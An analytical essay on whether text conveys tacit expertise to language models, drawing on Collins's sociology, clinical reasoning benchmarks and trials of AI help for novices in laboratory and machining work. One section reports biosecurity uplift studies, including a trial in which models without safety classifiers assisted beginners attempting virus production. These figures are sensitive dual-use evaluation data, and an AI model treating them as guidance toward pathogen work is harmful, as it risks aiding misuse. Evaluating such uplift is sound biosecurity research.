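Harry Collins's work on expertise is another reason to expect text to carry a lot. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2016) contrast contributory expertise, which belongs to people who do the work, with interactional expertise, which is fluency without the ability to practise. The idea comes partly from *Artificial Experts*, Collins's 1990 book about artificial intelligence.

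Collins is himself an example, a sociologist who does not do physics but spent 45 years among the physicists who detect gravitational waves. He has twice passed an Imitation Game, a test in which outsiders answer questions and try to be taken for members of a group. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), he argued that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but that an individual can learn the language without having that kind of body. On this view, people who have never seen colours can learn to talk about them as others do.

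This seems to favour language models. If surgeons' talk conveys much of what surgery is like, a model could learn it from their writing without ever operating. Collins has even said that in some senses "language contains practice". But interactional expertise is only fluency, so questioning a model cannot establish whether its advice would work in the operating theatre.

Collins is more cautious about models than his theory might suggest. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation than expert systems did, because they learn from a community's language. But he learned his physics mainly by talking to physicists, while a model learns only from what people put in writing. He thinks people often confuse the internet with the sum of human knowledge. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Birhane and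 McGann similarly object to what they call the assumption of data completeness, the belief that data can wholly capture a language.

Collins also thinks that the order of learning matters. Children first learn what counts as true from a few people who name things consistently, and research scientists learn their specialism in small groups that control who joins. A model takes in the whole internet at once, with reliable and unreliable text mixed together. Collins argues that a baby born able to read and given nothing but the internet would do no better than a model, so his objection doesn't depend on whether models are conscious.

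### What a scientific community silently ignores

Collins considers a community's sense of what to disregard a good example of what text leaves out. He once sent some gravitational wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that detectors of the standard design could not work. One conceded that it was professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, list eight reasons why, including that the physicists had never heard of the author or the journal and that the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of these judgements as tacit, and think physicists acquire them mostly through conversation during their training.

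When experts ignore a paper, the corpus contains the paper but no reply to it. If they openly reject a claim, their objections can enter the corpus too. Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered no, as one would expect given how much scientists have written against the claim.

However, text also contains indirect evidence of what experts ignore. Obscure journals appear rarely in the corpus, and authors whose work is ignored appear rarely in other people's reference lists. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" criteria similar to those experts use from written sources. They object that frequency is a poor substitute for judgement, because it would also rule out every radical new idea. Physicists paid attention to Joseph Weber's claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed, partly because he had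 earned their respect. But a scientist's standing also shows up in citations and in how colleagues describe the work in print.

Some experimental evidence supports this reply. *Out-of-Context Abduction* describes studies in which models absorbed more from sources that had proved reliable earlier in training than from sources that had not. Collins and his physicist co-authors also accept that models mostly follow mainstream science, because it dominates technical writing on the internet. Two physicists scored GPT-5.1's answers about the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, between 6 and 10 out of 10. The researchers had to supply ten fringe papers and instruct the model to treat them as authoritative to make it present fringe theories as settled.

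Recording more conversation might narrow the gap. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model among gravitational wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did. They doubt this would be enough, because Collins could not make all the physicists' judgements. He lacked the general apprenticeship in physics they had completed before specialising.

Collins and Thorne also argue that models get better at a problem mainly because people write about it. They tested this with the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In April 2025 they asked 20 models about a version played by the survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 advised switching to get the car, and none considered that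 a survivor might prefer a goat. All ten people who gave usable answers raised that possibility. The researchers had discarded four other answers, but the difference would be large even if all four counted as failures.

Missing text probably doesn't explain this result. Many novels and films about the end of the world involve shortages of food and fuel, so the relevant idea almost certainly appeared in the models' training data. Collins and Thorne suggest that the famous solution may have led the models to overlook the unusual detail, an effect researchers call overshadowing. A model can therefore fail at something its corpus covers well. Collins and Thorne also expected models to handle the puzzle within a year or two, once people had discussed it.

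Collins and Thorne's conclusion that models fail as soon as a question has no precedent in writing is too strong. In fields where a program can check the answers, models learn from their own attempts as well as from human writing. ChatGPT also handled a variant that Collins invented, in which the goats soil the floor on their way into the boxes, a success he and Thorne call a puzzle.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys the wider disagreement behind this argument, over whether models have something like human understanding or only match patterns. The ceiling applies in either case, because a person who understood everything they read, but had only the clinic's notes, would also have to say 14%.

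### A checklist for a particular skill

The following questions give a rough prediction of whether text conveys a skill. A "yes" to any of them suggests that it does. Nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Do practitioners write down the situation as well as the decision? In many fields they don't. A speaker from risk and security management, in AI Engineer's *Your LLM Ran Out of Knowledge* (2025), said of his own profession: "We don't write things down." He pointed out that newspapers report the start and the end of a corporate takeover, but not what happened in the room.
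2. If they leave out the cue, does it change something else that they record? The test orders in the clinic example are a trace of this kind. The trace also has to exist by the time the user wants advice.
3. Do the records include outcomes, and do they cover the ordinary cases as well as the remarkable ones?
4. Does anyone have a reason to spell the matter out? Beginners' questions, safety investigations and legal duties all make people write what insiders take for granted.
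5. Do many separate documents touch on it? If there are only a few, the model needs to be able to search for them, and the user's question has to suggest what to search for.
6. Do practitioners argue about it in writing? Spoken advice doesn't count unless someone records it, and neither does a shared habit of ignoring something.
7. Can the user observe the cue in the case at hand and describe it, or send a picture or recording of it?

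Questions 1 and 2 matter most, because if the answer to both is no, very little of the skill can reach a model through text, however many documents there are.

Computer programming does well on nearly all of these questions. Programmers publish the code itself, describe faults in writing, argue about repairs on public forums, and can paste the whole problem into a chat window. The photocopier technicians whom Julian Orr studied shared such knowledge mainly through stories told in conversation, so their trade fails on question 6. If they had posted those stories online, a model could have learned from them.

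Text conveys only part of the skill of judging capillary refill in a child with suspected sepsis. Charts record the finding and eventually the diagnosis, so a model can learn that delayed refill is a warning sign, but not how to tell whether refill is delayed. A parent who reports a normal refill may have checked it badly, and the model has only that report to rely on.

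## Testing bedside judgement

Licensing exams are a poor test of bedside judgement, because each question supplies all the facts and has one right answer. A doctor examining a feverish child first has to notice the signs, and experienced colleagues may then disagree about what they mean. Researchers have found several ways to test how well a language model weighs signs when no single answer is right. Testing whether a model can notice the signs is harder. In nearly every study, a clinician has put them into words before the model receives them.

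### Marking answers against a panel

The script concordance test is an exam for questions on which experts disagree. Each item gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information. The candidate rates how the information affects the hypothesis, and earns marks according to how many members of a panel of experienced clinicians gave the same rating (Hudon, Phan et al., 2025, *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*).

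Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis in a feverish three-year-old and then finds the child's hands are cold. The answer scale runs from −2 (sepsis is much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). Of ten panellists, six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. The mark for an answer is the number of panellists who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. So +1 earns 6/6 = 1, +2 earns 3/6 = 0.5, 0 earns 1/6 = 0.17, and −1 and −2 earn nothing because nobody chose them. Real panels are usually larger, and Hudon and colleagues give 15 to 20 experts as the recommended size.

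The format suits tacit expertise because panellists don't have to explain their ratings. For example, a doctor can choose +1 without being able to say why cold hands are worrying.

The scores are easy to misread, however. On this item, a panellist picked at random would earn 0.77 on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17). Good clinicians therefore score well below 100%, and a model's score means little unless it is compared with clinicians' scores on the same items. The scores also measure agreement with clinicians, whether or not the clinicians are right. A panel that shared the Flemish doctors' probable mistake about diarrhoea would give a lower score to a candidate who avoided it. Finally, the test supplies the new information in writing, so it doesn't measure whether a candidate could get that information by feeling the child's hands.

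Because panels are expensive, Hudon and colleagues tried using models instead. GPT-4o wrote a 32-item test, and three AI systems answered it with and without the course materials. Their answers became the marking key for 25 second-year medical students, who scored 22.8 out of 32 on average. The systems' answers correlated more strongly with the students' when the systems had the course materials (0.64, against 0.41 without). The researchers concluded that models given these materials can reliably simulate expert reasoning, but their study doesn't establish this because it compared the models with students, not human experts. Replacing the human panel also defeats the purpose of testing unwritten judgement, since the panel is the only part of the exam that brings in what clinicians know but have not written down.

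### How models scored

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues used this format to test language models. They assembled 750 questions from ten collections in several countries. Nine of the collections had never been public, so most of the questions were probably not in the models' training data. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished that training).

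The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* tested four models. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). The models matched or beat students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

The published paper (*NEJM AI*, 2025) covered ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives five of the scores: 67.8% for OpenAI's o3, 63.9% for GPT-4o, 58.2% for o1-preview, 55.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 52.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Again, none of the models reached the level of senior residents.

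McCoy and colleagues found that the models were overconfident, choosing the ends of the scale too often. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the most overconfident. Pittman, in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, quotes the paper's finding that these models "underused the 0 response". About 30% of the questions contained a red herring, a fact that should not change the diagnosis. The models treated these facts as significant about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*.

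That habit would affect about 27% of the questions. If the panels nearly always chose 0 on them, it could have lowered a model's score by up to 27 marks in 100, more than half of the marks each of the five models lost. The low scores may therefore reflect one specific fault more than a general weakness in medicine.

One possible explanation is the text corpus. People who write case reports and exam questions usually mention a detail because it matters, so a model rarely reads about a patient's sore toe that was irrelevant. McCoy instead attributes the errors to the fine-tuning that makes models give confident, helpful answers. GPT-4o's lead over the later o1-preview fits his explanation better, since a gap in the corpus would probably have affected both. But o3, also a reasoning model, did best of all, so training a model to reason can't be the whole cause.

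These scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, which developers have since replaced. McCoy's team has made the benchmark public, so others can run it on the models of late 2026. Until someone does, the 67.8% is evidence of a weakness in the older models but a poor guide to how often current models have it.

### Second opinions from emergency notes

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April. They tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. At three points in each patient's stay, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians read the record so far and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who had produced them,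 and usually could not tell whether a list came from a person or a model.

The table shows how often the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it. The second column is based on a description by Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026).

| Stage | What staff had recorded by then | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
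|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, main complaint, the triage nurse's note, first vital signs | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | Also the emergency doctors' notes, examination findings, laboratory results and scans | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | Also the admitting team's notes and examination | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in 51 of the 76 cases, and the two physicians were right in 42 and 38. Its lead was statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission.

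Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the cases. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved at first and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model suggested that the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, might explain the decline, and it was right. All the information it needed was in the record, and a model can read a long record in full without tiring.

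The study provides much less evidence about bedside judgement, because o1 worked from what clinicians had already noticed and recorded. By the time it received the triage note, a nurse had looked at the patient, decided what was worth mentioning and put it into words. By the second stage, a doctor had also examined the patient and written down what they saw and felt. The record then included test results too, and the choice of tests reflected what the doctor suspected.

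The two physicians also worked only from the record. They could not see whether a patient was grey or listless, so the experiment removed the advantage a doctor gets from being in the room. Brodeur and colleagues stress that they tested only text, which leaves out cues such as how distressed a patient sounds.

Panthagani also objected that the physicians in the comparison were specialists in internal medicine, who do not normally work at triage. Panthagani's other objection was that an emergency doctor's first aim is to find conditions that could kill the patient, which may mean listing a heart attack ahead of the more likely heartburn. A doctor who does this well could score badly on a list of five. In a separate experiment on written teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues did count the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, and o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them, not significantly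 more than the doctors did.

She also notes that all 76 patients were eventually admitted. The sample therefore included no one the doctors had sent home, and an unrecorded sign can matter most when a patient is sent home by mistake.

The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), objected to the scoring in the study's other experiments. In one, on treatment decisions, o1-preview scored a median of 89% and doctors using conventional resources scored 34%. The marking scheme mostly awarded points for each sensible item and took none away for unnecessary ones, which favoured long answers. In another experiment, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. The plan still earned the second-highest mark, "helpful". Five of the six experiments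 compared the model with doctors from earlier studies.

These are good reasons to discount the 89% figure, but they apply less to the emergency experiment, where everyone could list at most five diagnoses and the doctors and models read the same records. The critics explain the narrowing gap at admission differently. Panthagani points out that admission is the stage internists are used to, while allenlimd argues that broad lists help most when there is little information. The experiment included only two physicians, so it can't settle this. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield also noted, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that the study did not analyse which patients the model got wrong.

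The emergency experiment is good evidence that a model can interpret notes at least as well as a competent doctor who has only the notes. A newer model would probably do better still, but I would draw the same conclusion.

Clinicians record some of their judgement in notes as expressions of doubt, such as "possible pneumonia", but models can lose it. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked 9,184 such expressions in 1,200 clinical documents on a five-level scale of certainty and tested three models on them. The models often preserved the original wording of doubt less than half the time and had trouble telling neighbouring levels apart. A doctor who relies on a model's summary may therefore read a firmer diagnosis than a colleague intended.

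### How the marking rule shapes the result

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published the same month as the *Science* study, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic about models' ability to list possible diagnoses. They presented 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, in stages to 21 models, including o1, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. At each stage the models answered questions that had several correct options.

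All of the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once they had the full information, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a statement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. But their failure rates often exceeded 80% on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

This study, however, counted any answer that was not completely correct as a failure. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only 20% of the time. Its failure rate will be 80% even though its lists are mostly right. Overall accuracy in the study was between 81% and 90%, which fits this explanation. Brodeur and colleagues instead gave credit to any list that contained the right diagnosis, whatever else was on it, so the two studies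 conflict less than their headlines suggest.

Rao and colleagues also switched off web search and any optional reasoning settings to assess the base models. A doctor using these products with their normal features might get better answers. However, the cases come from a public website, so some models may have seen them in training.

Giving the case in stages is closer to real practice than giving it all at once. But the models received the next set of findings whatever they had answered, so the design can't show whether a model would have thought to ask if the child's hands were cold. Asking the right question is the closest a text-only model can come to noticing such a sign.

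The marking rule still affects the scores of recent models. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* (October 2026) tested ten of them on the next step in treating bowel cancer that has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Overall, 56.4% of the answers fully matched the reference decision, and individual models ranged from 49.1% to 63.0%. The overall figure fell to 45.5% when the researchers also marked down answers for leaving out details, such as how long treatment should last. The prompt had not explicitly required most of these details, and it limited the rationale to 50 words. The stricter rule in effect tested whether the models knew which details a specialist would expect without being told, which is a form of tacit expertise.

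### Local practice in Kenya

Most medical text comes from rich countries, so a model might know the standard treatment but not how a rural clinic works. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues tested this in Kenya in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026). Nurses from three counties wrote thousands of scenarios from their own work. The researchers sampled 507 and collected answers from five models and from Kenyan doctors, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. Six Kenyan family physicians then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing the source of each answer.

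The models scored higher on nine of the eleven criteria. For agreement with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The gap was smaller for attention to local culture and resources, where the doctors averaged 4.33 and the best model, o3, averaged 4.86. These results are evidence against the idea that models are incompetent outside the countries that produce most of their text.

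But the comparison favoured the models. The researchers told them to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, while the doctors answered as they would when advising a nurse. The doctors' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Doctors scored worst on leaving out critical information, but some of what they left out may have been things any Kenyan nurse already knows. A marker who reads only the answer can't easily tell a dangerous omission from a reasonable assumption, so the test may have penalised the doctors for relying on knowledge they share with nurses. Mwaniki and colleagues warn that low scores may reflect sensible, resource-aware decisions and that high scores do not prove better care.

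The markers also agreed poorly with each other. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.55 depending on the quality and the source of the answer. Neither the models nor the markers could take local conditions into account, such as a clinic having run out of a drug, unless a nurse had written them into the scenario.

### Tests with real patients

In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, researchers gave models structured clinical data and chest X-rays from 120 patients. ChatGPT-5.2's diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis for 65.0% of the patients, Microsoft Copilot's for 63.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's for 48.3%. The physicians' primary diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis for 90.8%.

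Part of the gap of about 26 points may come from what doctors see and hear in the consulting room. But the reference was also a physician's diagnosis, so it was likely to match the first physician's in doubtful cases, and the models may have been worse at interpreting the data they did receive. Adding an X-ray does not give a model everything a doctor observes at the bedside, since it shows the lungs but not how the patient struggles to finish a sentence. The same limit applies to the image questions in Rao and colleagues' study, which used X-rays, scans and heart tracings. Several models scored 6 to 10 points higher on those questions than on text-only ones, but the questions were different and may have been easier.

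None of these tests gave a model the sound of a cough or a video of the patient. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, could provide a basis for such studies.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024, where a model commented on clinicians' entries during their daily work. The model's advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewing physicians judged some of it harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final record. In 118 cases (8.0%), the advice fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. The reviewers had only the records, so they could not tell when a clinician had followed or ignored the advice because of something they saw in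 the patient.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by measuring patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one, also in 16 Kenyan facilities, which enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit, and there was no sign of harm.

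Failures were rare, which limits what the trial could detect. A trial of this size has a good chance of finding a fall from 2.0% to about 1.2%, but could easily miss a smaller one. This estimate ignores the grouping of patients by clinical officer, which makes detection harder. The trial also tested the clinician and the model together. A clinical officer who noticed that a child was listless could act on it without typing it in, so the trial can't show how the model would have done alone.

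### Separating noticing from weighing

A study could measure the two halves of bedside judgement separately. One doctor examines each patient and estimates the risk of serious illness. A second doctor and the model each estimate the same risk from the first doctor's notes alone. The researchers then find out which patients were seriously ill and compare the accuracy of the estimates. If the doctors are equally skilled, the difference between them shows how much the notes leave out. The difference between the second doctor and the model shows how well the model weighs what the notes contain.

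In the earlier example of the clinic whose notes never mention the bedside cue, the first doctor would catch 100 of the 140 ill patients by referring the 200 who have the cue. The second doctor and the model would have no way to choose between patients, so each would catch about 28 by referring 200 at random. Comparing only the second doctor with the model would show a tie, but each would have caught about 72 fewer ill patients than the first doctor.

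Each of the existing studies lacks one of these estimates. Brodeur and colleagues compared a model with doctors who read the same notes, but did not score the doctors who had examined the patients. The lung clinic study included diagnoses from the physicians and the models, but none from a doctor working from the same data as the models.

The study would also have to follow up patients whom the first doctor sent home and be large. At the rate of missed serious infections found in Flanders, only about 18 of 10,000 children whom doctors had judged not seriously ill would have a serious infection.

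## Testing laboratory and craft skill

Laboratory and workshop skills are easier to test than bedside judgement because researchers can inspect the product, checking whether cells survived or a metal part matches its drawing. They can therefore test the same skill with written questions and with work at the bench. In laboratory biology, separate teams have run these two kinds of test on largely the same models from 2025. The models did very well on the questions but gave beginners much less help at the bench.

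### Virologists' know-how in written questions

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, designed the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) to examine the practical know-how that virologists pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that sixty-eight virologists drew more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next. Other virologists reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio discarded any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

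Specialists averaged 22.1%, although they could use the internet and answered only questions about methods they had named as their strengths. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the specialists on the questions those specialists had answered.

The marking rule helps to explain why specialists' scores were so low. In the same test, as described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the candidate reads between four and ten statements and must pick out all the correct ones, so small errors add up as they did in the test on MSD Manual cases. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right 22% of the time, and someone who is right 85% of the time gets 44%. On these assumptions, o3's lead is about 11 percentage points per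 statement, a smaller gap than its doubled score suggests.

SecureBio attributes the lead to the wisdom of the crowd. The correct answer to each question is whatever a few virologists agreed on. An individual specialist knows some methods well, while a model has read scattered remarks by hundreds of specialists in papers, patents and online forums. This fits the evidence that models can combine hints from many documents. But an answer key based on consensus also means that the test, like a script concordance test, rewards agreement with experts. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it is hard to say which was right.

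A question can also include only what its author could put into words or show in a picture. As with the triage notes that o1 read, an expert has already noticed the problem and decided which details matter. An image can convey something the author could not describe, such as the look of a dish of cells, but the author still chose the image. The test is therefore good evidence that models have picked up much of the advice that laboratory colleagues give one another, but it does not measure whether anyone could carry out that advice by hand.

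### Beginners at the bench

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest test of that second question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Everyone had four hours of training in using models before the assignment. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

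Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment, though they could try as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

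The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and they ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. GPT-5 became available to participants towards the end.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models did so, and five without. The table combines the paper's results with the rounded figures for single tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

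| Task | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest gain was in cell culture (P = 0.059). The test was one-sided, so if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would appear about 6% of the time. A two-sided test, which also counts gaps in the other direction, would give a P value of about 0.1. Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). That comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison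 of everyone who enrolled because it excludes people who dropped out, although almost the same number dropped out of each group.

Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a gain of about two and a half times, with a small gain the most likely. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models completed the step.

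Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to models came to see them as less useful, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

### What forecasters and smaller studies suggested

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The table gives the median forecast for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

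| Forecasters | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, yet their forecasts of how many beginners would succeed were the least accurate. One possible explanation is that specialists no longer notice how much they know, and so underestimate how hard their work is for a newcomer. Surgeons who teach an operation similarly leave out most of the decisions in it. The explanation is tentative because there were few virologists and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The virologists' median forecasts of how much the models would help implied a proportional gain of about a third, the smallest of any group and close to the pooled estimate.

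An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more encouraging result, but with only ten people. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees who had never done such work to carry out a three-day procedure with harmless materials. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the study did not show what people could do with a model alone.

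The pilot is useful mainly for the researchers' observations. In a preliminary round, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1 in a mode that searches the web at length, but some participants then found the answers so detailed that reading them slowed their work.

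Beginners do much better on written tasks when they can use language models. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of biological experiments on difficult questions and design problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and beginners with models scored higher than the experts on three.

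The 4.16-fold gain on written work and the 1.4-fold gain at the bench come from different people and different measures, so the comparison is rough. But the models were mostly the same, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the lower end of the range for written work (2.63) is just above the upper end for bench work (2.62).

### Why the models helped less at the bench

Low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect, explains a good deal about the trial's main result, in which 5.2% of people completed the core tasks with models and 6.6% without them. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would therefore have missed an increase from 6.6% to about 12% nearly two times in three.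 If two more people in the group with models had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, so the result provides very little evidence that models are useless or harmful. It does make a very large benefit unlikely.

The results for individual tasks don't fully fit the explanation that the gain was modest because text can't teach bodily skill. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. But more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet, and models helped most with this task. Models gave no visible help with cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right materials, which can be done at a desk.

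However, both groups could watch videos, so the trial cannot show how much difference the videos made. It measured what a model adds to the internet, and YouTube may already have supplied much of what beginners needed to see. If so, a model would look more useful to someone without videos, but mostly because it would replace a resource that nearly everyone has. The participants' preference for YouTube also suggests that watching someone do the work conveys things that a written answer leaves out.

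Wrong advice is the best-documented reason for the failure in cloning. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. These errors have little to do with tacit expertise, since the correct answers were explicit and a specialist could have checked them on paper. Hong and colleagues note that newer software built for biology makes far fewer such errors.

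Beginners may also have asked the models poor questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often scored higher than beginners using models, so the beginners were failing to get, or to accept, the models' best answers. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is the easiest way to ask whether cells look healthy. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and neither did those who uploaded more images. This doesn't settle the matter either, because struggling participants may have asked more questions.

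One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that such a trial measures the model and its user together. It could underestimate what people will achieve once they learn to use models well or have better tools built around the models. A written test could overestimate what they will achieve, because an expert has already turned the problem into a good question.

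The two trials enrolled only beginners, so they provide no direct evidence about trained scientists, who can recognise a bad answer and know what to ask next. They also used models that developers have since replaced. Active Site intends to repeat its study, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of late 2026. According to the METR post, the first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with access to models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

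### Planning how to machine a metal part

Nobody has run a trial of this size in a machine shop, but engineers have tested whether models can plan the work, which is the part of a machinist's job that is easiest to put into text. Karvonen (2025), who has experience in both AI research and machining prototype rocket parts, describes such a test in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*. Models had to explain how to make a small brass part on a lathe, which spins the part against a cutting tool, and a mill, which moves a spinning cutter across a clamped part. Most machinists in a prototype shop would consider the job routine.

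Nearly all the models misread the picture and so failed before they began planning. They overlooked flat surfaces and holes, or described holes that were not there. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features, and it did so in about one attempt in four. Its plans then failed for other reasons.

One of these was chatter, the vibration between tool and part that ruins the surface. The part was more than ten times as long as it was wide, and machinists start to worry about chatter at a ratio of about three. Gemini did not account for this. When Karvonen asked about it, Gemini suggested a tailstock, a support that presses on the free end of the part. Textbooks recommend this for long parts, but the pressure can bend thin, soft brass.

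Karvonen's own solution was to start with a bar about four times as thick as the finished part and cut down to the final width in a single deep pass, so that the uncut metal holds the thin section steady. This method contradicts the usual guidelines, and machinists learn it from mentors. The model lacked this knowledge, which practitioners rarely write down.

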